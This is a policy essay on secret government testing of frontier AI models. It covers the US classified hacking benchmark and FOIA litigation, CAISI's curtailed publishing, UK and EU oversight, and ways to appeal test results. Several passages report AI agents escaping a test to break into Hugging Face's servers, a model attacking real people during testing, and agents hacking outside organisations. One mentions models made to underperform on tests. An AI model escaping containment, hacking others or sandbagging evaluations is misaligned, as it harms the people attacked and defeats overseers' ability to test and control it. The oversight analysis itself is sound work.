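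Developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access under a separate, voluntary framework. They can also use it to ask whether a model they are building is covered, and to work with officials on choosing the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than news reports suggest when they describe the access, as they often do, as 30 days before release.

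The order's clause against compulsory licensing does not limit officials' other legal powers, and the government used one of them ten days later. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company suspended access to both worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Officials first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how they were chosen. On 30 June the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

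Protect Democracy alleges that nobody had used this export-control power on access to an AI model before. A developer that saw this happen has an obvious reason to accept the next voluntary invitation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, suggests they consider how the episode affects companies' compliance. It also points to the opposite weakness, that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

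The NSA director answers to the president, who can dismiss the director, and to Congress, whose intelligence committees can demand classified briefings. The agency also has an inspector general. But none of them represents the developers whose models the director judges, and the order gives developers no enforceable rights.

### What the American centre still published

CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called, had been the public side of American AI testing. On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. He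 still asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its work and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August (Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's assessment reports and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and he requested answers by 1 September. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply. That usually requires a committee subpoena, which normally needs the support of the committee's majority.

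By November the usual summary was that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", in the words of the Associated Press. That is too broad. The centre's own list of news at NIST shows three assessments after June, all of Chinese models:

- GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, on 17 July
- Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, on 23 July, jointly with the UK institute
- GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, which released the model on 14 August

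The list also includes two later guidance documents: one on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the draft on measuring uplift. It contains no separate assessment of an American model from this period.

The effect of the June order is harder to judge. The last American model with its own entry on the list was released in late 2024, after the American and British institutes tested it together. The halt may have stopped reports that were about to appear, but the public had already gone about 18 months without one. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements for access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models did not provide for public transparency either.

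Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president had told it in his AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate". The main findings on GLM-5.2 concern its abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and do not cover politics. But this omission may predate the reported halt. The five subjects NIST listed for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, were hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

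These assessments still include American models for comparison. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of a named model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Kimi K3 report a week later gave only an average for the best American models, without naming them, so readers can learn how far behind Kimi was but not which American model is the most dangerous.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told the outlet. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)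 reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

People who knew about the meetings told reporters that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, only a few government employees are allowed to use the model, and logs must record who does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials from several parts of the administration take part.

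When one agency reviews a model, Congress can summon its director to answer for the review. Joint review by officials from several offices can weaken that accountability, because each official can say the others were responsible.

The framework covers only closed models, but all three assessments that the centre published after June concern Chinese models with openly released weights (the numbers a user needs to run a model). The public can therefore read about models that the secret process leaves out, but not about those that go through it.

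Secrecy could also weaken the programme, because it depends on companies volunteering. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

On 9 September a coalition of campaign groups asked the president to release the text. Semafor counted more than two dozen groups, from both left and right. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

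### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law that lets anyone request government documents. It wanted the framework's text, the terms for participants, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for reports of software flaws that the same executive order had called for. One agency replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days, and others missed the deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before the case is decided (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

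In its complaint, Protect Democracy sought the rules around the tests and the threshold. It wrote that it was not seeking classified information, including the tests and the threshold themselves. It argued for speed because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials would have applied the secret rules several times by the end of an ordinary lawsuit.

Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy produced 132 pages within two weeks, but had blacked out almost everything in them. Readers could learn almost nothing beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussion.

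On 30 October the government gave its fullest answer. It had found 30 more records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
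| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The grounds for secrecy look stronger for the names of trusted partners than for the criteria used to choose them. The government says the names come from developers' customer lists, which companies have an ordinary interest in keeping private. That interest doesn't cover the criteria, which a company that failed to become a partner would want to see.

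The national security ground applies only to properly classified information. The official's remark in August suggested that the framework was unclassified, and the White House had by then discussed it with companies. The government could still be right, because a senior official can classify a document even after someone has requested it. But a judge may want to know when and why the framework was classified.

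Courts usually protect internal advice given before a decision, but are less willing to protect rules an agency has adopted and applies. That weakens the case for withholding a finished framework as "deliberation". The government also relies on the presidential communications privilege, which is broader and can cover final documents.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling by 6 November, but the case has produced some accountability. The government has had to confirm that a seven-page framework exists, give its date, and explain to a judge, who can reject its reasons, why it is withholding the document. It also had to identify a record about the scheme's legal authority, and it chose a draft order from nine days before the president signed the final order.

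### Who controls the testing centre

Even a full release would reveal little about whether testers can report a result the president dislikes. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to lead CAISI and removed Burns four days later. Khanna notes in his letter that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre, which became CAISSI in the autumn.

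In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to the AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the administration might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget is only $10 million a year.

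Informal White House influence over CAISI is worrying because it makes it harder for Congress to hold anyone responsible for a change to a report. CAISI has never been legally independent, since it ultimately answers to the Commerce secretary, who serves the president. But when orders go through the formal chain of command, Congress knows whom to ask. If the secretary orders a change to a report, a committee can call the secretary to explain it. If a White House aide suggests the change over the phone, the secretary can truthfully say that the department gave no such order, and presidents often resist letting their advisers testify.

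The story contrasts AI testing with car safety. A US agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Its accountability comes largely from routine publication, since people would notice if one manufacturer's results went missing. It cannot come from the agency's place in the government, because the agency also belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president.

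### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute formally resembles its American counterpart. It too is part of a government department. The government created it without an Act of Parliament, and it tests unreleased models with their developers' agreement. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. A minister could legally order it to stop publishing at any time.

ABC News puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the UK spends roughly $80 million a year. The British institute also publishes awkward findings about named American models, including the investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of its own tests. Publishing such findings is risky for an institute that depends on developers' goodwill.

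Parliament also has easier access to the people in charge. The secretary of state normally sits in Parliament and answers questions there. The Commons committee on science and technology can call the minister and the institute's staff as witnesses, and the National Audit Office can examine whether the department spends its money well. These bodies can make someone explain publicly why a report did not appear, though none of them can decide whether an answer key is right.

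The two countries' information laws also differ. A British department that withholds something on grounds of national security or commercial interest must usually show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and an independent commissioner can review that judgement. The American exemption for properly classified records does not require this weighing. But a British department can withhold material from the intelligence agencies without weighing the public interest, so a hacking test written by GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, might be as hard to see as a classified American one.

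The July accident exposed a weakness in the British arrangement. The institute had run the test that went wrong, and it also judged when it was safe to resume testing. It was open about this, but no outside body had to agree with its judgment.

### Why governments keep tests secret

Officials have serious reasons for secrecy. Leaked items can spoil any held-out test, but leaks from hacking tests can also do direct harm. The most realistic hacking tests might use flaws in real software that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing those flaws would let criminals use them. Even a description of a test could reveal which flaws the NSA knows about and which methods it uses, and foreign governments would study both. Results can be dangerous too, because attackers who read that a particular model can break into the control systems of water plants would know which model to use or steal, possibly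 months before the plants can protect themselves.

Secrecy also helps officials get access to unfinished models, because developers don't want rivals to read about the weaknesses. If officials published every finding immediately, fewer developers would volunteer, and a government without the legal power to demand access would learn less.

These arguments all concern particular pieces of information, so they cannot justify hiding everything about a test. The table separates the pieces:

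| Part of the test | Main danger of publishing it | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Almost none | Judge whether the test concerns the right danger |
| Method | Some developers may learn how to make a model underperform | Notice poor tools, too few attempts or safeguards left on |
| Error rates | Very little | Decide how far to trust a pass or a failure |
| Threshold | Developers may aim just below it | Check that everyone faces the same rule |
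| Items | High, through training or unrepaired flaws | Check the answer key |
| Results | Depends on the detail and the timing | Compare models and question the decision |

The American government has shown that it can publish detailed information about its tests. For Kimi K3, NIST named the public benchmark it used, ExploitBench, and said that it contains 41 recent flaws in V8, a part of Google's Chrome browser. The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They stated how many attempts the model got, how much text it could process in each attempt, and which safeguards they had switched off in the American models used for comparison. They warned that the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

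These details let outsiders draw their own conclusions, which they could not have done if NIST had published only its verdict that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" its rivals. On ExploitBench, Kimi never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. With zero successes in 41 tries, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi's success rate on similar tasks still reaches about 9%. On the simulated network, Kimi completed the attack once in ten attempts, which fits a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the 10% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

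Defenders of secrecy can object that Kimi K3 was a special case. Its developer was about to let anyone download it, so American officials could only warn people about it. A report on an unreleased American model might help attackers while the developer was still adding safeguards. This is a good reason to delay the report until the model's release, but not to withhold it afterwards, when customers and attackers can both try the model. A government that reports only on a rival country's models also gives the public a lopsided picture, even if every report is accurate.

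Delaying publication of the details can solve much of the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the company about 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Officials could similarly publish a short summary of test results when the model comes out and a fuller report after a fixed delay. The fixed delay would be less useful the more exceptions officials allowed.

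Private companies have already published sensitive material quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had released a 37-page report on how this happened. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups invited by OpenAI, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Protect Democracy's complaint cites this as the kind of disclosure that helps others prevent a repeat. An attack that is over is less sensitive than an ability nobody has used yet, so the comparison has limits. But it shows that a company with a lot to lose could explain a serious failure within about six weeks.

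### Thresholds and items

The threshold is the hardest part to judge. Keeping it secret should make it harder for developers to aim just below it, but they may be able to work it out. If a developer learns each model's score and whether the model counts as covered, it could use a suitable spread of models to halve the range of possible thresholds with each try. Seven tries would narrow a 100-point scale to less than one point. Real developers submit fewer models and the scores vary by chance, but over a few years the largest companies would probably learn roughly where the threshold is, while the public and smaller competitors would not.

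A government could publish the rule in words and keep the number secret. For example, the rule might cover any model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. Outsiders could debate whether that is the right danger to focus on, and a developer could not easily train a model towards a written description.

The agency could also prove later that it had not changed the threshold. Before testing, it would put the items, the settings and the threshold in one file and run the file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even a single digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The agency would publish the hash and keep the file secret. Years later, an inspector could run the file through the same formula and check that the result matches the published hash.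 The file would also need to include some random text. Otherwise, if the threshold were the only unknown, someone could find it by trying every number from 0 to 100 until the hashes matched.

This would cost almost nothing and reveal no test items. It would prevent officials from changing the rules after seeing a score, but it could not show that the rules were good.

Items should stay secret while a test is in use, but they don't have to stay secret from everyone. Outside experts with security clearances could check a sample of the answer key, and the NSA's inspector general could check that staff followed the procedure. The agency could publish items after retiring them, except those involving flaws that remain dangerous.

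Error rates are the easiest part of a test to release and probably the most neglected. Suppose a government reported that its test caught nine of ten models known to have a dangerous ability and wrongly flagged one of ten without it. Congress would learn a great deal about how well the government's test works, while an attacker would learn almost nothing useful.

### Federally funded research centres

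Another way to restore a missing check is to have someone outside the agency run the tests. One proposal would have a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) run them. FFRDCs do long-term work for the US government but are not part of it. A university, non-profit or company runs each one under contract. MITRE, a non-profit, already runs one for cybersecurity on NIST's behalf.

Such centres are well suited to secret testing. Federal rules let them see sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms. They can also pay more than the civil service, which helps in a field where developers offer very high salaries. Such a centre would be less likely to be suspected of favouring an owner than Scale AI, which Meta partly owns.

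They are less independent of the government. Each centre has a sponsoring agency that pays for the work and usually controls what it may publish. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme, the catalogue of software flaws that security teams worldwide rely on, would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months. A test centre in that position would hesitate to embarrass its sponsor.

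Congress could reduce this problem by funding the centre several years in advance, naming more than one sponsor and giving the centre the right to publish its methods and error rates. It could also require copies of classified reports to go directly to the intelligence committees. Without such terms, the White House could silence a research centre almost as easily as it reportedly silenced CAISI.

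The outside centre would need new money. If 40 specialists cost $350,000 each a year, including offices and security, the total would be $14 million before they rented any computers, which is more than CAISSI's entire budget. Taking the money from CAISSI would leave the government without staff who could tell whether the centre was doing good work. The Congressional Research Service has noted that the executive order relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources and roles its benchmarking process requires.

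An outside centre would also need access to the models. Unless Congress made testing compulsory, developers could refuse that access, as they can refuse the government now. One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain systems before they go into use.

### A clearinghouse for evaluations

A cheaper proposal is a clearinghouse that collects test results but runs no tests itself. GOLD EAGLE is also called a clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws, not AI models' scores. Agencies, developers and outside testers would submit results in a common format, giving the model's exact version, what the test was meant to measure, the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error. If two agencies reported very different scores for the same model, anyone with access could see the difference and ask why.

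Eight staff would cost $2.8 million a year at the same assumed rate. The larger burden would fall on the people who supply the data, especially small research groups, because they would have to document tests that they now record only for themselves.

A voluntary clearinghouse would attract flattering results. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten tests. A developer whose model won five could submit only those five and appear to win every time. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. Since 2007, American law has required researchers to register many trials soon after they begin and to post the results, usually within a year of finishing. Many researchers have missed the deadline, and regulators have seldom punished them, so a clearinghouse would need penalties that someone will enforce.

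The clearinghouse would also become a target for attackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract them, and a complete record of what every model can do would be worth stealing. The clearinghouse could hold only summaries and leave the detailed records with the testers, but checks would then be slower.

The clearinghouse is the better place to start, because it costs less and would be useful whoever runs the tests. NIST could build on the public list it already keeps. For each American model the government has examined, it could add an entry after release with the date, the agency that ran the test and the ability it was meant to measure. Congress would then know which agency to contact, and attackers would gain nothing from the entry.

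## How a test result could be appealed

An appeal is a way for someone affected by a test, a score or a decision to get it reviewed and changed. A clearinghouse might show a developer that two agencies had scored its model differently, but the developer would still need someone with the power to correct the wrong score. A public comment form is not enough, because nobody has to act on the comments.

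### What people could contest

| Point of dispute | Who could know enough to object | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| An item | A specialist who can read the question and the official answer | The team that wrote the test |
| The scoring | Anyone with the model's answers and the marking rules | The testers, by marking again |
| The running of the test | The developer, if it can see the settings and records | The testers, by running the test again |
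| The threshold | Anyone who knows the number and the reasons for it | The agency, minister or parliament that set it |
| The classification | The developer and its competitors | The agency that applied the rule |
| The consequence | The developer, its customers and people the model might harm | The agency or a court |

Judges are most useful for the disputes in the last two rows, which are about whether an agency followed the law. They are much less useful for the first three, because few judges can tell whether an answer about laboratory chemistry is right. If courts were the only route of appeal, many ordinary mistakes in a test would go uncorrected.

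### The pyramid question

In October 1980, about 830,000 American school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admission test. One question showed two pyramids, one with four faces and one with five. It asked how many faces would still be exposed if someone joined the pyramids at a triangular face. The official answer was seven, because joining them hides two of the nine faces.

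Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old from Florida, answered that the joined pyramids have five faces. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains that two pairs of neighbouring faces line up exactly, so each pair becomes a single flat face. According to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, Lowen had 48 of the 50 mathematics questions marked right, but was sure about this one and built a model to prove it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, accepted his answer and raised almost 250,000 scores at a cost of $110,000, or about 44 cents a score.

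Lowen could object because he knew which question he had lost a mark on and could work through it again. ETS would probably not have found the mistake from its own data. In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) analysed the answers of almost all the students and concluded that even detailed statistics would not have pointed to the mistake. This is probably because most strong students made the same mistake as the test writers. Statistics are better at finding faults in scoring. In 1998 the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, corrected 15,500 subject exams after a statistical review found an error in how it had matched the scores to earlier years (Education Week, 1998).

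An agency that keeps its test questions secret can check its scoring well and still miss an error in the answer key for years. It needs people outside the original team to read the questions.

The pyramid case also shows the weakness of appealing to the organisation that made the mistake. Soon after Lowen's success, a Harvard graduate student, Lawrence Denenberg, found an abstract argument for a third answer, eight. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, an ETS spokesman agreed that it was correct but said ETS would not change the scores again because the test was not meant for mathematics professors. The refusal may have been sensible, since hardly any 16-year-old would have reasoned that way, but students had nobody else to appeal to.

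### The European rules

The EU has the most detailed written procedure. It starts with the classification of a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, high-impact capabilities. The developer can include arguments that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the classification stands.

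The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Once six months have passed, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

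These rules work better for a model that has changed than for a test that was wrong from the start. If a chemist discovers in the seventh month that the answer key has always contained an error, the Commission could reply that the error is not new. A developer whose arguments failed at the notification stage cannot request reassessment at all, because the article offers it only for models that the Commission designated itself.

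The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law. The article does not mention any way to contest the score. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August, adds some protection. A developer can object to an outside expert who lacks independence, and the Commission has to consider whether the expert had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. But the Commission can make the developer turn off logging that would record the test. This keeps the test items secret, but it may leave the developer with no evidence if the testers used the wrong settings.

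Developers get the fullest hearing when the Commission wants to fine them. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. A draft of the regulation had allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the file without redactions if they agree not to show it to their client. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

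Developers have fewer specified rights against other decisions. They normally get a chance to comment first, but in an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. The Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out, but a score alone is probably not a decision. In 1981 the Court refused to hear IBM's challenge to the Commission's preliminary charges in a competition case because they were only a step towards a decision. An AI developer would likewise have to wait until the Commission acted on the score.

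The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as reported in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December no developer appeared to have publicly contested a classification, and no fine or court case under these rules had come to light, so it is still unclear how the appeal provisions work in practice.

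### Routes in the United States and Britain

Under Section 5(c) of the White House order on the classified hacking benchmark, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. American presidents put this clause in most of their orders. It does not cancel rights that come from the Constitution or Acts of Congress, so a developer who challenges a test result has to rely on one of those.

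One possible route for an appeal is the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000. It lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, and to reconsider if it refuses. Guidelines from the White House budget office also require "influential" scientific information to be clear enough for outsiders to reproduce the results, with exceptions for confidential data. Moonshot AI could in principle use the Act to dispute NIST's published scores for Kimi K3, for instance by showing that the testers used faulty settings.

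The Act covers only information that an agency gives to the public, which leaves out a classified score. It is also hard to enforce in court. A salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce used it to demand the data behind official advice that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. In 2006 a federal appeals court threw out their lawsuit, holding that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. That court covers Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters.

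In Britain, people with a sufficient interest in a public body's decision can ask the High Court for judicial review, normally within three months. The judges consider whether the body had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and made a decision that a reasonable body could have made. If not, they usually send the decision back for the body to make again. The UK AI Security Institute cannot block a release, so a developer would have to challenge something else, such as the Institute's publication of a damaging score that the developer had no chance to check first.

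Thresholds are especially hard to overturn this way. Between January and June 2012, two English exam boards raised the marks that pupils needed for a C in GCSE English, an exam that most pupils take at 16. Some pupils got a D in June for work that would have earned a C in January, and they sued together with schools and councils. The judges accepted that the boards had treated the two groups differently but dismissed the case in 2013. The boards had raised the marks to keep the year's results comparable with those of earlier years, which was a rational aim even if it was hard on the June pupils.

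Standards bodies have internal appeals. In ISO, a national member can appeal against a committee's action to the level above, and eventually to the organisation's council. It can argue that the committee broke the rules or that its action would harm trade, safety, health or the environment. A company has to persuade its country's member to appeal on its behalf. ANSI, the American coordinating body, accepts appeals from anyone directly and materially affected, but its reviewers consider only whether a committee dealt fairly with an objection, not who was right about the technical point. All these appeals concern the text of a standard, so a developer whose model failed a test written to that standard would still have to complain to whoever ran the test.

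### A contested score of 67%

Suppose the European AI Office tests a model with the 600 chemistry questions from the earlier examples. The model's training was too small for the law to presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The model gets 402 right, or 67%, and officials regard any score above 65% as a sign of such capabilities. The margin of error makes this result doubtful, and the company also suspects that the answer key is wrong.

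1. **Request.** The Commission tells the company that it plans to designate the model and invites comments. The company asks to see the questions. Officials worry that it would train on them, so they let two outside chemists read them at the Commission's offices. No specific rule requires this outside the procedure for fines, so the company depends on the Commission's willingness.
2. **Review.** The chemists find 30 wrong answers in the key. On 21 of these questions the model had chosen the same wrong answer as the key, so it had received marks it did not deserve. On six it had chosen the right answer and received nothing, and on three it was wrong either way. The corrected score is 402 − 21 + 6 = 387, or 64.5%.
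3. **Decision.** The Commission can drop the designation. It can also go ahead, because the law lists other criteria besides benchmarks, such as how many businesses use the model.
4. **Court.** If the Commission goes ahead, the company has about two months to sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The designation normally stays in force in the meantime.
5. **Reassessment.** After six months the company can ask the Commission to look again. A low score on a revised test would probably count as a new reason. The old errors might not.

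The review in the second step could easily have hurt the developer by raising the model's score. If the model had matched the wrong key only six times and given the right answer 21 times, the corrected score would have been 417, or 69.5%. A capable model is more likely to show this pattern, so a developer who contests the key of a test for dangerous abilities risks a higher score.

Going to court may not help much either. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the power of large online platforms. ByteDance had passed numerical thresholds but argued that it was an exception, as an AI developer can also do. The General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*. In July it dismissed the case because ByteDance had not sufficiently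 substantiated its arguments, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced. The judges found that the Commission had made a legal error about which revenue to count. The error did not affect the outcome because ByteDance had also passed an alternative threshold based on market value, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). ByteDance then appealed the judgment.

That judgment came ten months after the designation, even though the court had fast-tracked the case. Technius, the company behind the adult video site Stripchat, sued in 2024 over its designation as a very large online platform. It got its judgment in October 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). In that time, a developer would probably have released several successors to a language model.

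Under the US framework, the same company would have trouble starting an appeal. Suppose it volunteers the model for the classified hacking test, and the model scores two points above the threshold. Officials may tell the company only that the model is covered. The company cannot show that 30 answers are wrong, because nobody working for it has seen the questions, and it may not know how close the score was. It can ask the NSA director to reconsider, or lobby the officials the director must consult, but none of them has to respond.

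The company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review the final actions of federal agencies. The government would reply that the scheme is voluntary and that the designation therefore has no legal consequences. If the court agreed, it would dismiss the case without considering the test. The company could also leave the scheme and release the model anyway, but it would then risk export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Act.

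The AI company could still make a constitutional claim. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had been entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. The AI company might win the same right, but it still couldn't see any questions from a classified test.

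### People harmed by a model that passed

Nobody involved in a test has much reason to contest a pass. The developer has the result it wanted, and the agency would have to admit a mistake. The people with the best reason to object may not learn that the test existed until after the model has hurt them.

Suppose a chatbot's model passes an official safety test, and the chatbot then gives dangerous advice to a patient with depression. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, in the EU anyone can complain to the AI Office about certain AI products, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model. The patient's family could therefore complain about the chatbot if the same company made the chatbot and its model. But according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, they cannot use this route for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, which include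 the duty to evaluate the riskiest ones. Only companies that build products on a model can complain about those breaches, through a separate channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Those companies know the models well, but they depend on the developers they would be complaining about.

The family could also sue the developer. New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A pass in an official test would not automatically defeat such a claim. The family might win compensation, but the model would keep its pass and the agency would keep using the test.

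Suing the testers is harder, though people have done it. In 1979 a two-month-old American baby, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral vaccine in a batch that federal officials had approved for release. American law generally protects the government from lawsuits over decisions involving policy judgement, but in 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed because the family alleged that officials had broken specific rules that left no room for judgement. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 1998 that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as safe owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

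The American ruling gives agencies an incentive to make vague promises about testing. An agency that promises to test every model in a fixed way can be sued if it doesn't do so, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" is much less exposed to lawsuits. Congress could remove this incentive by writing the main testing duties into law.

EU environmental law offers a better way to correct the result when an AI model wrongly passes a test. It lets environmental groups formally ask an EU institution to review its own decision and challenge the reply in court. A similar rule for AI would let a patients' group send the AI Office evidence that a model should have failed, and the office would have to retest the model or give reasons for refusing. Patients would not need to see the test questions, because their evidence would be about how the model affected them.

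### Delay, leaks and rich companies

Companies could use appeals to postpone restrictions on a dangerous model. When the possible harm is severe, an agency can prevent this by keeping the restriction in force during the appeal. It can also reject hopeless appeals quickly. In the chemistry example, a company that disputes only eight questions cannot win, because the model would still have only 394 marks, or 65.7%, even if the company were right about all eight.

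Testing the model again with new questions would be much faster than going to court, but the number of retests needs a limit. A model that would average 67% over many such tests has about a 16% chance of scoring at or below the 65% line on any one of them. Over three retests, its chance of doing so at least once is about 40%. The agency should therefore allow a fixed number of retests and combine the results rather than accept the best one.

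Leaks are a more serious problem, because any appeal about a question requires someone to read it. Independent experts could review the questions in a secure room, sign a promise of secrecy and report only which ones were faulty. The EU's rules for fines already contain most of the provisions needed for this. Outside experts must not be employed by the developer, and they must inform the Commission if they join it or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

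The experts could start by reading a random sample of the questions and ask for the rest only if they found a fault. If 30 of 600 answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 questions has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The agency would then replace the questions the experts had read.

A known weakness of sealed review is that the reviewer often cannot ask the excluded party to explain the evidence. British courts sometimes hear secret evidence with the help of special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent someone's interests but usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person. As a result, the advocates often cannot tell which facts the person could have explained. This is a minor problem for an answer key, since a chemist can check an answer without the developer's help. The running of the test is harder to review, because the developer may be the only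 one who knows that its model performs strangely under certain settings. But the agency can show the developer the settings, since they don't reveal any questions.

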